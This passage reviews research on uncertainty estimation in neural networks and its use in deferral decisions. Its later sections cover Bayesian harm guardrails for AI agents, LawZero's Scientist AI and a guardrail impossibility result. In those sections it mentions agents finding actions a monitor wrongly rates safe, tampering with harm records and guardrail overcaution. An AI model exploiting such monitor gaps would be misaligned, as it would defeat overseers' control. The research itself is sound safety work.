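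Temperature scaling divides the scores behind a network's probabilities by a constant, which the modeller chooses using held-out data similar to the training data. With two labels, a score difference of 4 means 98% confidence, and dividing the scores by 2 lowers this to 88%. A clean image and a corrupted one with the same scores get the same reduction, so the method cannot correct for corruption. When Ovadia and colleagues randomly replaced some of the input categories in a dataset of advert clicks, the median calibration error was higher with temperature scaling (0.113) than without it (0.097).

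The results were worse for data with no correct label among the available choices. Most methods gave high-confidence predictions when networks trained on digits received pictures of letters. In another test, networks learned to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences, then received a mixture of those ten and sixty others. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were right.

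### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Artificial blur and noise may poorly represent the changes in data that occur in practice. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with more realistic changes, such as a different hospital scanner or a new location for wildlife cameras. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both familiar and changed data. Ensembles improved calibration further, and ensembles of fine-tuned models gave the best results. Networks that share pretrained weights may disagree very little, as de Jong and colleagues found, but their overall confidence can still be well calibrated.

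Methods that improved calibration on changed data often made it worse on familiar data. A method that lowers confidence everywhere would have this effect, because it would correct overconfidence but make an already calibrated model underconfident.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared twelve methods for estimating the uncertainty of numerical predictions on seven datasets. In the hardest test, five of the datasets required predictions outside the training range, such as the strength of concrete older than any in the training data. The other two involved a new kind of engine fault and an air-quality sensor used into the winter. All the methods aimed for 95% coverage. On data like the training data, the conformal methods reached at least 94.6% on every dataset. In the hardest test,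 average coverage was between 40% and 75% for the eleven methods that always gave an interval, and no method was consistently better than the others.

The methods failed in different ways. Intervals from decision trees stopped changing beyond the training range. Gaussian process intervals widened there, but how much depended on the kernel, and choosing the kernel with the training data changed coverage by up to 47 percentage points in either direction. Some of these intervals reached full coverage only because they were twice as wide as the whole range of outcomes. Ensembles ranked their errors correctly, but their intervals were too narrow. The twelfth method, a conformal method that reweights old cases to resemble the new ones, produced no interval for 85% of the hardest cases. For concrete, its intervals contained the outcome in only 67% of the few cases where it produced one.

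If an ensemble's disagreement has the right pattern but is too small, one remedy is to increase it. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) uses one constant to adjust each network's confidence and another to adjust how far the networks differ. Suppose two networks give log-odds of 3.1 and 2.9 in favour of "cat" for a familiar photograph, and 5 and 1 for an unfamiliar one. The average probability of "cat" is 95% for the first photograph and 86% for the second. Tripling each network's distance from the average log-odds leaves the first probability at 95% but lowers the second to 52%, whereas temperature scaling would have lowered both.

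On text classification, this reduced the log loss by up to 15% compared with existing calibration methods. But the modeller still chooses the constants using held-out data from the original task. Lawal and colleagues found that the improvement from this kind of tuning on familiar data had almost no correlation (0.04) with the improvement in their hardest test.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on large networks

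Most of these methods approximate the Bayesian answer only roughly, so a closer approximation might give better warnings. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a 20-layer ResNet and on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They used 512 TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. The ResNet's CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 for ordinary training, and produced 720 sets of weights.

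No one can be certain that such a run has converged. But separate runs gave similar predictions for most test images, so the averaged predictions are probably close to the exact Bayesian ones.

On familiar data, these predictions had better accuracy and log loss than an ensemble of 50 networks, for both images and text. On corrupted images the ensemble was well ahead:

| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 |
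|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Langevin sampling | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% |

The most careful Bayesian calculation lost almost 19 percentage points of accuracy, and on heavily corrupted data it was less accurate than a single ordinary network. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that when Bayesian methods that use less computation do well on corrupted data, it may be because they approximate the posterior badly.

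A less accurate method can be at least as good at recognising unfamiliar images. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was slightly better at this than the ensemble. It gave a random photograph of a house number a less confident prediction than a random CIFAR-10 photograph 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the ensemble. For CIFAR-100, which contains other kinds of objects, the figures were about 86% and 85%. Calibration results on corrupted images were mixed.

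### Weights that the training data does not determine

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains the loss of accuracy. In the standard collection of handwritten digits, some pixels near the edge are black in every image, so their value is always zero. A first-layer weight that multiplies such a pixel has no effect on any training prediction, so the likelihood doesn't depend on it. If the prior treats weights as independent, the weight's posterior is the same as its prior, however many images there are.

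If a pixel is black in every training image, the training data don't determine the weight attached to it. Ordinary training usually penalises large weights, which pushes this weight to zero, while Bayesian averaging uses many values drawn from the prior. The difference affects predictions only when noise makes the pixel bright.

For a small example, suppose a network's output is

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\max(0,\;x_1+w\,x_2),$$

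where $x_1$ is a useful pixel and $x_2$ was zero throughout training. The data has already fixed the weight on $x_1$ at 1, and $w$ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. For a new image with $x_1=1$, the predictions are:

| Brightness of $x_2$ | Ordinary prediction | Bayesian mean | Epistemic standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.76 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 1 | 4.51 | 6.18 |

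The Bayesian mean rises because the function cuts off negative values but keeps large positive ones. In a model that is linear in its weights, positive and negative values of $w$ would cancel, so only the width would change. Many such pixels together distort the prediction much more. A hundred of them at brightness 3, each with its own weight, would add a variance of 900 to the sum inside the brackets, compared with 9 for one pixel.

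The extra width in this example is a reasonable warning, since the training data contain no evidence about what the second pixel means. The ordinary prediction is right if the pixel is irrelevant, and averaging then makes it worse, but if the pixel matters, the ordinary prediction is wrong and its width doesn't show the error.

The same thing happens with any linear combination of inputs that stays constant across the training data. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal, the data determines the sum of their weights, but the difference between the weights keeps its prior spread. Noise that changes only one of the pixels makes the predictions depend on that difference. Izmailov and colleagues show that the argument also applies to convolutional networks when combinations of pixels are constant within small patches. This fits their finding that Bayesian networks did badly on noisy digits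 but much better on rotated or shifted ones. In the earlier experiment with the ResNet, the strongest pixelation reduced Bayesian accuracy to 44%, compared with 69% for ordinary training. Ensembles largely avoid the problem because ordinary training pushes every member's undetermined weights towards zero.

Scarce data makes the problem worse. A hundred digit images of 784 pixels can vary in at most 99 independent directions, so at least 685 independent combinations of pixels are constant across the images. Izmailov and colleagues found that Bayesian neural networks can do worse than ordinarily trained ones when the training set is very small.

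They propose a prior with little variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. It made the Bayesian networks more accurate on most kinds of corruption and competitive with ensembles, although ordinary training was still more accurate on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. In the example above, this prior would keep $w$ close to zero, so the prediction would stay near 1 with almost no epistemic uncertainty. The prior improves accuracy by assuming that new kinds of variation don't matter, but this also removes the extra width that would warn that an input is unlike the training data.

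### When exact inference does not flag unfamiliar inputs

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that Bayesian inference does not by itself make predictions wider on unfamiliar inputs. In their thought experiment, a model allows only two functions, which differ at every input. Once data from a small region has ruled out one of them, no epistemic uncertainty remains anywhere. This confidence is justified if one of the two functions is correct. A prediction can therefore be reliable on an unfamiliar input, so detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different task from detecting unreliable predictions.

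The choice of kernel can have the same effect in a Gaussian process. Take the earlier example of one observation at $x=0$ with noise variance 0.1, and compare the squared-exponential kernel with a periodic one, $k(x,x')=\exp\bigl(-2\sin^2(\pi(x-x')/2)\bigr)$, under which every function repeats itself at intervals of 2. The variance of the function value is then:

| Distance from the observation | Squared-exponential kernel | Periodic kernel |
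|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.666 | 0.983 |
| 2 | 0.983 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.091 |

The squared-exponential variance returns to its prior value, but with the periodic kernel the variance is as low at distance 10 as at the observation. That low variance is right if the function keeps repeating, but far too low if it stops. D'Angelo and Henning fitted both types of kernel to periodic data. The periodic kernel had about half the test error, 0.014 against 0.029, but its uncertainty did not show where the data ended. They conclude that there can be a trade-off, because prior knowledge that helps a model predict in new regions also narrows those predictions.

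A very wide ReLU network corresponds to a Gaussian process whose prior variance grows with the size of the input, unlike one with a squared-exponential kernel. Its uncertainty about an image therefore depends on the size of the pixel values as well as on whether the training set contained similar images. D'Angelo and Henning trained such a model to tell pairs of digits apart, using 1,000 images for each pair. It was much less certain about one test digit than about one picture of clothing. They deliberately chose extreme cases, so this doesn't show how often the model is less certain about a digit than about clothing.

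Bayesian networks can still detect unfamiliar images well in practice. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained networks on small sets of digits and tested whether their scores could separate new digits from clothes and three collections of written characters. These are the average chances of ranking an unfamiliar image above a digit, where guessing would give 50%:

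| Score | 500 training images | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, ordinary network | 47% | 73% | 79% |
| Total entropy, Bayesian network | 86% | 92% | 96% |
| Mutual information, Bayesian network | 87% | 90% | 95% |
| Nearest-neighbour score, Bayesian network | 90% | 94% | 96% |

The Bayesian network's advantage was greatest when data was scarcest, unlike in Fellaji and Pennerath's experiments, where ensembles trained on few photographs did worse than chance. Part of the advantage may come from better classification, since with 500 training images the Bayesian network classified about 93% of digits correctly and the ordinary one about 84%. Raina and Schmah also tuned the prior, using mean-field inference instead of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

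The advantage almost disappeared when they fine-tuned pretrained networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The average was 91% for total Bayesian entropy, 90% for the ordinary network and only 69% for mutual information. They used a narrow prior centred on the pretrained weights, which may have left too little disagreement for mutual information to measure.

### Priors on functions and distance-aware networks

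Uncertainty far from the data depends on which functions the prior favours, so one response is to choose the prior over functions directly. D'Angelo and Henning show that wide networks with cosine activations behave much like a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel. In problems with two inputs, they found the same pattern when they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on moderately wide networks, with low uncertainty near the data and high uncertainty elsewhere. They expect uncertainty to follow the density of the data much less closely when there are many inputs.

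Other researchers keep the usual activations and adjust the prior on the weights until the network's functions resemble those of a chosen Gaussian process. D'Angelo and Henning point out that the modeller must choose in advance the region of inputs where the two should match. Outside it, they can behave quite differently. The method therefore works for unfamiliar inputs only if the modeller has guessed roughly where they will be.

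Distance-aware networks measure how far a new input is from the training data, using their internal features instead of raw pixels. Gillis and Trappenberg describe several versions. DUQ measures the distance to the centre of each class, SNGP puts a Gaussian process on top of the features, and DDU estimates how densely the training data fills the surrounding feature space. Each needs only one trained network and one pass per prediction. Gillis and Trappenberg rate DUQ, DDU and a related method, DUE, among the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, though their judgement is qualitative and comes from a survey.

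In their experiments with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, Izmailov and colleagues compared the Bayesian network's confidence with a score based on the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how widely the features vary in each direction. The distance score ranked house numbers as less familiar than CIFAR-10 photographs 99% of the time, compared with 88% for the network's confidence. For CIFAR-100, the figures were 88% and 86%. In the digit experiments by Raina and Schmah, the score that worked best on average was also based on distances, measured between the networks' outputs for new and training images. Such scores are good for deciding when to reject an input, but they don't show how wide the prediction should be.

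A Gaussian process on the features gives a full prediction. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested this method on satellite images with added cloud. Under heavy cloud, the Gaussian process roughly halved the models' overconfidence but did not eliminate it, with little change in accuracy. Temperature scaling left the calibration error almost unchanged at 0.40, and ensembles helped only partly.

Ovadia and colleagues had less success with a Gaussian process on the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network. It did no better than their other last-layer methods, which were worse than an ordinary network on corrupted images. The Gaussian process receives only the features from the earlier layers, so if those layers give a strange image the same features as a familiar one, the prediction will be just as narrow.

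## Systems that act on their own uncertainty

The tests so far compare stated uncertainty with actual outcomes. Some systems also use the width of a prediction to decide what to do next, such as whether to run a slow calculation or ask a doctor. A width that is too small causes mistakes because the system skips steps it needed, and one that is too large wastes time and money on unnecessary steps.

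### When to act and when to defer

*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) derives the basic rule, which is to choose the action with the lowest average loss over the predictive distribution. (Simeone uses gains instead of losses, which is equivalent.) The actions can include handing the decision to a person, or a safe option with predictable results. If deferring to a person carries a loss of $c$, the system should act only when the lowest average loss among its other actions is below $c$. This lowest average loss is the measure of uncertainty $h$ from Bickford Smith and colleagues. The value of $c$ should include the delay, the person's time and the losses from that person's own mistakes.

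Suppose a plant has run a chemical process five times. The peak pressure averaged 7 bar with a sample standard deviation of 1 bar, and the vessel bursts above 10 bar. A burst costs 1,000 units. An engineer can prevent a burst by supervising the next run, which costs 10 units. The plant should therefore run unsupervised only if the chance of exceeding 10 bar is below 1%.

The plug-in prediction puts 10 bar at three standard deviations above the mean, which has a probability of 0.135%. The expected loss is 1.35, so the plant runs the process. With the standard reference prior, the Bayesian prediction is a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, and the probability is 2.6%. The expected loss is 26, so the plant calls the engineer. If further runs leave the average and standard deviation unchanged, the decisions are:

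| Past runs | Expected loss, plug-in | Expected loss, Bayesian | Bayesian decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.35 | 26.0 | Call the engineer |
| 10 | 1.35 | 9.4 | Run unsupervised |
| 20 | 1.35 | 4.3 | Run unsupervised |

More test runs are therefore another way to defer, though they can reduce only the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

The rule also depends on the far tail of the prediction when the possible loss is large. If a burst cost a million units, the decision would depend on whether the probability of a burst was below one in 100,000. Five runs are too few to show whether the normal distribution is accurate that far into the tail.

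Simeone points out that a plug-in estimate of an action's average gain is too optimistic about half the time, even with a lot of data. The Bayesian average is a reliable estimate if the prior and the model are right. A more cautious approach is to consider every distribution reasonably close to the observed frequencies and choose the action with the best worst case. If this set contains the true distribution with 95% probability, there is also a 95% probability that the action's real average gain will be at least as good as its worst case.

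This protection can require a lot of data. Suppose the plant records only whether each run ended in an accident, and there have been none. Laplace's rule of succession puts the risk below 1% after 99 runs. An exact 95% upper limit on the risk falls below 1% after 299 runs. Simeone gives a general formula that works for any set of outcomes, but it requires about 21,900 runs to reach the same threshold.

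Researchers are more likely to publish a system that worked than one that failed, so we can't infer from published successes how often acting on uncertainty works. These examples are most informative when the researchers also ran the same system without its uncertainty estimates, or checked its decisions against correct answers.

### Molecular simulation

A molecular dynamics simulation moves atoms in steps of a few femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) and needs the force on each atom at every step. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces but are slow, so researchers often train a faster model, called a force field, to approximate them. To get the training data, they used to choose thousands of atomic arrangements in advance and run a quantum calculation on each.

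Jinnouchi, Karsai and Kresse (2019), in *On-the-fly machine learning force field generation*, instead select the arrangements automatically while the simulation runs. They built the method into VASP, a widely used program for quantum calculations on materials. The force field compares each atom's surroundings with stored reference surroundings and computes energies and forces as weighted sums of the similarities. The weights are the unknown parameters, so Bayesian linear regression gives a predictive variance for every force.

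At each step, the program goes through the following procedure:

1. It predicts the forces and their Bayesian errors.
2. If it ran a quantum calculation within the last ten steps, it normally moves on, to avoid collecting near-copies of the same arrangement.
3. Otherwise, it compares the largest force error on any atom with a threshold, and runs a quantum calculation if the error is larger.
4. After about five new calculations, or sooner if the error reaches twice the threshold, it refits the force field.

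The program sets the threshold itself. Just after each refit, it records the largest Bayesian error for the next arrangement, which is usually very similar to one it has just learned from. The threshold is the average of the last ten of these errors, provided they are reasonably stable. The threshold starts at zero, so the program runs many quantum calculations at first and fewer later.

Jinnouchi and colleagues tested this on aluminium, silicon, germanium, tin and magnesium oxide, as solids, as liquids and at the boundary between the two. The program skipped more than 99% of the quantum calculations, which made training over 200 times faster. It typically kept fewer than 500 arrangements, compared with 2,000 to 12,000 in earlier work, although the earlier force fields often had to cover a wider range of conditions.

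The saving alone doesn't show that the Bayesian error picked the right 1%. Running the same number of quantum calculations at regular intervals would be a useful comparison, because neighbouring steps are so similar that most calculations are redundant anyway. The threshold is also relative to the force field's recent performance, so an error below it doesn't mean that the forces are accurate enough for a particular purpose.

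Jinnouchi and colleagues found that the error estimate was correctly large at the start, when data was scarce, but changed little between different atomic arrangements. They added a second measure of how well the stored references cover a new arrangement. This measure was more sensitive but numerically unstable. It was often close to zero when the real error was fairly large, and it hardly ever triggered a calculation.

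A better check is whether the finished force field gives the right melting point. The researchers took 500 to 1,000 arrangements from the simulations, ran quantum calculations on them, and used the differences to correct the result. LDA, PBE and SCAN are different approximations for how electrons interact, and the temperatures are in kelvin:

| Material and quantum method | Force field | After correction | Experiment |
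|---|---|---|---|
| Germanium, LDA | 814 | 814 | 1,210 |
| Aluminium, PBE | 871 | 837 | 933 |
| Silicon, LDA | 1,207 | 1,298 | 1,685 |
| Silicon, SCAN | 1,786 | 1,825 | 1,685 |

Across the 17 combinations of material and method, the largest correction was 91 K, for silicon with LDA, although the stated uncertainty of the original figure was only 5 K. That uncertainty came from the finite length of the simulation and did not account for errors in the force field. Six of the corrections were below 10 K.

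With LDA as the quantum method, germanium needed no correction, but its predicted melting point was about 400 K too low because the force field had reproduced LDA's own error. The Bayesian error can't show this because it only estimates the difference between the force field and the quantum calculation.

Even so, this is a favourable setting for acting on uncertainty. When the program defers a step, it can get the answer from a calculation that takes a known amount of computation, and researchers can later check the steps it didn't defer. Wrongly skipping a calculation spoils a simulation but hurts nobody.

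### Robot control

A robot that learns by trial and error can need thousands of attempts, which would wear out real hardware. It needs fewer if it learns a model of its own movements and practises on the model, but a model learned from a few seconds of data is wrong in many places. PILCO, which Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen introduced in 2011, deals with these errors by including the model's uncertainty in the planning. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015) gives a full account.

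The standard test is a cart on a track with a pendulum hanging from it. The controller has to swing the pendulum up and balance it by pushing the cart left and right. PILCO starts with random pushes and fits a Gaussian process that predicts how the state will change over the next tenth of a second. It then uses this model to improve the controller, tries the controller on the real cart, adds the new data and repeats.

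Planning a 2.5-second attempt takes 25 predictions in a row. The first gives a normal distribution over the next state. The second starts from that uncertain state, so its output is generally no longer normal. PILCO replaces this output with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance, then makes the next prediction. The uncertainty of each step carries over into the next, so a plan that reaches states unlike those in the data usually ends with a wide range of possible states.

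PILCO then chooses the controller with the lowest expected cost. The cost of a state at distance $d$ from the target is $1-\exp(-d^2/2\sigma_c^2)$, which levels off at 1 for states far away. In one dimension with $\sigma_c=0.25$ metres, the expected costs are:

| Average predicted position | Standard deviation 0.1 m | Standard deviation 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m from the target | 0.999 | 0.85 |
| At the target | 0.07 | 0.76 |

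Far from the target, the wide prediction scores better because it includes some chance of ending up close, while near the target the narrow prediction is much better. PILCO therefore explores uncertain movements early on and avoids them once it can reach the target. Exploring this way is the opposite of deferring when uncertain, and it makes sense for a cart that can safely fail but would be dangerous for a robot working next to people.

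PILCO learned the task on a real cart from 17.5 seconds of practice. Deisenroth and colleagues report that it needed at most a tenth of the practice used by any other method that had learned the task from scratch. PILCO also learned to stack foam blocks with a $370 robot arm, using about 50 seconds of practice for each controller.

They also tested planning without the uncertainty, keeping the Gaussian process but using only its average prediction. The success rate on a simulated cart fell from 94.52% to 0%. Early data from random pushes rarely includes states near the target, so the model has to extrapolate there, and its average predictions are essentially arbitrary. Planning on them led to trajectories that ended far from the target, where the objective function is almost flat, so small changes to the controller barely affect it.

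Because the rest of the system stayed the same, this is strong evidence that PILCO needs the uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the widths were accurate. Part of the benefit comes from the shape of the cost function, since a wide prediction reaches the region near the target and so gives the optimiser a gradient to use. Another comparison suggests that the amount of uncertainty matters too. PILCO succeeded on the simulated cart about 83% of the time with a faster approximation that tended to underestimate the variance, compared with about 95% with the usual method.

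PILCO's predictions can also be too narrow, because it treats model uncertainty as fresh noise at every step. Suppose the model is unsure of a constant drift, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per step. After 25 steps, the position's standard deviation is $25\times0.1=2.5$, because the same error repeats. Treating the errors as independent gives only $\sqrt{25}\times0.1=0.5$. Deisenroth and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but note that replacing each prediction with a normal distribution usually overestimates the width.

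### Referring uncertain scans to doctors

In medicine, deferring usually means sending a case to a doctor. The simplest method is to refer the cases the model is most uncertain about, but this doesn't always minimise expected loss. Suppose the loss is 100 units for missing a disease, 10 for treating a healthy patient and 4 for a doctor's review. If the probability of disease is $p$, sending the patient home has an expected loss of $100p$ and treating has an expected loss of $10(1-p)$. Both are above 4 when $p$ is between 4% and 60%, so referral minimises expected loss in that range. A patient with a 5% risk should therefore see the doctor, while one with a 65% risk should go straight to treatment, even though the second prediction is far more uncertain.

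Hullman and colleagues similarly argue that counting correct final diagnoses is not enough to judge doctors' decisions. A doctor may be right to follow up a possible melanoma even if psoriasis is more likely, because missing a melanoma is much worse than missing psoriasis.

The best-known tests of referral use retinal photographs from people with diabetes, who can lose their sight to diabetic retinopathy. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (2017), Christian Leibig and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout to decide which photographs a doctor should see. Britain's National Health Service recommends that screening detect at least 85% of diseased eyes and clear at least 80% of healthy ones. The system met both standards after referring between 0% and 20% of the photographs, depending on the network and dataset. The uncertainty also identified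 unfamiliar kinds of images on some tasks but not others.

When a network refers its most uncertain scans to doctors, the overall error rate includes the doctors' mistakes as well as the network's. Suppose a network misclassifies 100 of 1,000 scans, and the 200 most uncertain scans include 60 of those errors. If doctors read those 200, the network's error rate is 5% on the other 800, compared with 10% on the full set. But if the doctors misread a fifth of the referred scans, which are probably the hardest, they add 40 errors to the network's remaining 40, and the overall error rate falls only to 8%.

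A harder test is whether referral still works at a hospital that contributed no training data. Neil Band and colleagues set up such a test in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2021), training on American scans and testing on Indian ones. In the example above, suppose the network makes 200 errors per 1,000 scans at the new hospital, and only 50 of those errors are among the 200 most uncertain scans. The other 800 scans then have an error rate of about 19%, and a doctor who sees only the referred scans would not notice. A hospital would therefore need to check the threshold on some of its own scans.

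Both retinal studies used existing photographs with recorded diagnoses, so they can show that a network's uncertainty helps to find its errors, but not whether referral improves patients' health. That also depends on how doctors respond to a referral and what else they know about the patient. Hullman and colleagues note that experts often have information the model lacks, so even a perfectly calibrated probability doesn't determine what the doctor should do.

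### A bound on the probability of harm

Researchers have proposed using Bayesian uncertainty to stop an AI system from taking dangerous actions. Before each action, a separate model estimates the chance that the action would cause harm and blocks it if that chance is too high. Averaging this estimate over the posterior may not be cautious enough, because the average can be low even when one plausible theory predicts disaster.

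Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose judging an action by its highest probability of harm under any theory that remains plausible. They compare this to a committee of experts in which one unknown member has the right theory. If the committee allows an action only when its most worried member considers it safe enough, any action it allows is also safe enough according to the member who is right.

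The difficulty is deciding which theories still count as plausible. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory and $P(\tau^*)$ its prior probability, which has to be above zero. When a new observation $z$ arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies $1/P(\tau^*\mid D)$ by

$$\frac{p(z\mid D)}{p(z\mid\tau^*,D)}.$$

If $z$ comes from $\tau^*$, this ratio averages at most 1, because averaging cancels the denominator and leaves the total probability under $p(z\mid D)$. So $1/P(\tau^*\mid D)$ doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. This means that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below $\delta P(\tau^*)$, however long the system runs. The observations don't have to be independent.

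The system therefore ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the total probability of that theory and all those above it. If $\alpha<\delta P(\tau^*)$, the true theory stays in this set with probability at least $1-\delta$. As long as it does, the true probability of harm is no higher than the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set.

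Here is an example with three theories:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 8% | 1% |
| C | 2% | 50% |

The averaged probability of harm is 1.17%. With $\alpha=0.01$, all three theories stay in the set and the bound is 50%, so a limit of 5% would block the action. With $\alpha=0.05$, theory C drops out and the bound is 1%, which is lower than the average. The bound can therefore be less cautious than ordinary averaging if $\alpha$ is too large.

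If the prior and the losses are right, averaging minimises expected loss, and using the maximum blocks too many actions. The argument for using the maximum is that the posterior probabilities may be badly wrong even though the true theory is still in the set.

### How the bound did in a small test

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a simple game. On each of up to 25 turns, an agent chooses among ten options with unknown average rewards. It wants high rewards, but a reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the game. There are 1,024 possible theories about how the options' features determine their rewards, all equally likely at the start.

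With a very small $\alpha$, the bound blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it blocked little and explosions were common. At intermediate values, it performed much like averaging over the posterior, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, so the test doesn't show that the bound has a clear advantage over an ordinary Bayesian prediction.

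The theorem is also hard to use in practice. Each theory has a prior probability of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00005. For larger values of $\alpha$, the bound was still above the true probability of harm more often than the theorem promises. But this overall rate is misleading, because when $\alpha$ was large, the method usually underestimated the risk of actions with a true 50% chance of causing an explosion, and most of its overestimates were for safer actions.

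Even the right probability of harm for each action doesn't make a sequence of actions safe. A version that knew the true theory still had many explosions when the limit was a 10% probability of harm per action. Twenty-five actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

### Objections and open problems

The most important assumption is that the true theory is among those considered. Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent data, a version of the result holds without this assumption, because the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. But the bound then covers only the harm those theories predict, and even the closest theory can be badly wrong in a new situation, as a straight line fitted to a curve can be.

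A longer list of theories is more likely to include the true one, but also more likely to include, for almost any action, a plausible theory that predicts harm. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem. They also don't know how to compute the posterior for realistic theories, how to find the most worrying theory quickly, or how to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into something with a probability. If the model is approximate, the agent proposing actions might also learn to find ones that the model wrongly rates as safe.

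Another problem is that data about harm comes from a recording process. One theory may predict when harm happens and another when the system records it. The two theories make the same predictions until someone tampers with the records, and after that the data favours the wrong one. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the bound could help prevent the first act of tampering, since both theories would still be in the set.

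*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a more general limit. For a language model that can produce any finite text, a computer program can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs break the policy. If no such algorithm exists, a program that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. This rules out a general guarantee against both kinds of mistake, but it is consistent with the bound from Bengio and colleagues, which allows for a small chance of failure and for blocking harmless actions.

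### The proposal in late 2026

Yoshua Bengio has since founded LawZero, a non-profit, to build the "Scientist AI" proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a new argument for the system's safety. The system would approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language. It would treat most text as evidence that somebody made a claim, and estimate separately whether the claim is true. A guardrail would withhold an answer if releasing it raised the estimated odds of harm by more than a set amount, compared with giving no answer.

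This guardrail uses the system's estimate of the averaged posterior probability, with a margin for error, instead of the highest probability under any plausible theory. The main theorem also answers a different question, which is whether training might produce a predictor that systematically hides danger:

$$\text{probability of a dangerous predictor}\ \le\ C\times R.$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training loss, before training favours any of them. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If $R$ were one in a million and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most 0.1%. The paper argues that $R$ is tiny because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that $C$ is modest because training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Both arguments are plausible, but the inequality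 gives no useful number until someone estimates $C$ and $R$ for a real system.

The guarantee also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes caused by limited data or computing. It is relative to the Bayesian posterior, and whether the data contains enough information for that posterior to reveal a hazard is a separate question in the paper. A predictor that matches the posterior perfectly still counts as safe in this sense, even if the posterior is narrow and wrong about a new danger.

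The predictor can answer a question directly or by averaging over possible explanations, and the two answers should agree. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether they do in current language models, and points out that if they don't, a model's answer depends on how someone breaks up the question. For example, a model might directly give a 1% chance that an action causes harm, but also give a 10% chance of a chemical leak and a 30% chance of harm if there is a leak and none otherwise, which comes to 3%. With a limit of 2%, the guardrail would allow the action based on the first answer and block it based on the second. This problem would disappear if the two answers agreed, but both could still be wrong.

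A guardrail has to trade off missed dangers against blocked harmless actions, as the game with explosions showed. LawZero writes in its summary of the safety argument that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, which may be true of training the predictor but not of using it in a guardrail.

In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany. The organisation plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems, according to Be Giant's favourable November 2026 article, *How to keep AI in check?* A useful demonstration would test the guardrail on dangers that are rare or missing in the training data, and count both the harmless actions it blocked and the harmful ones it missed.
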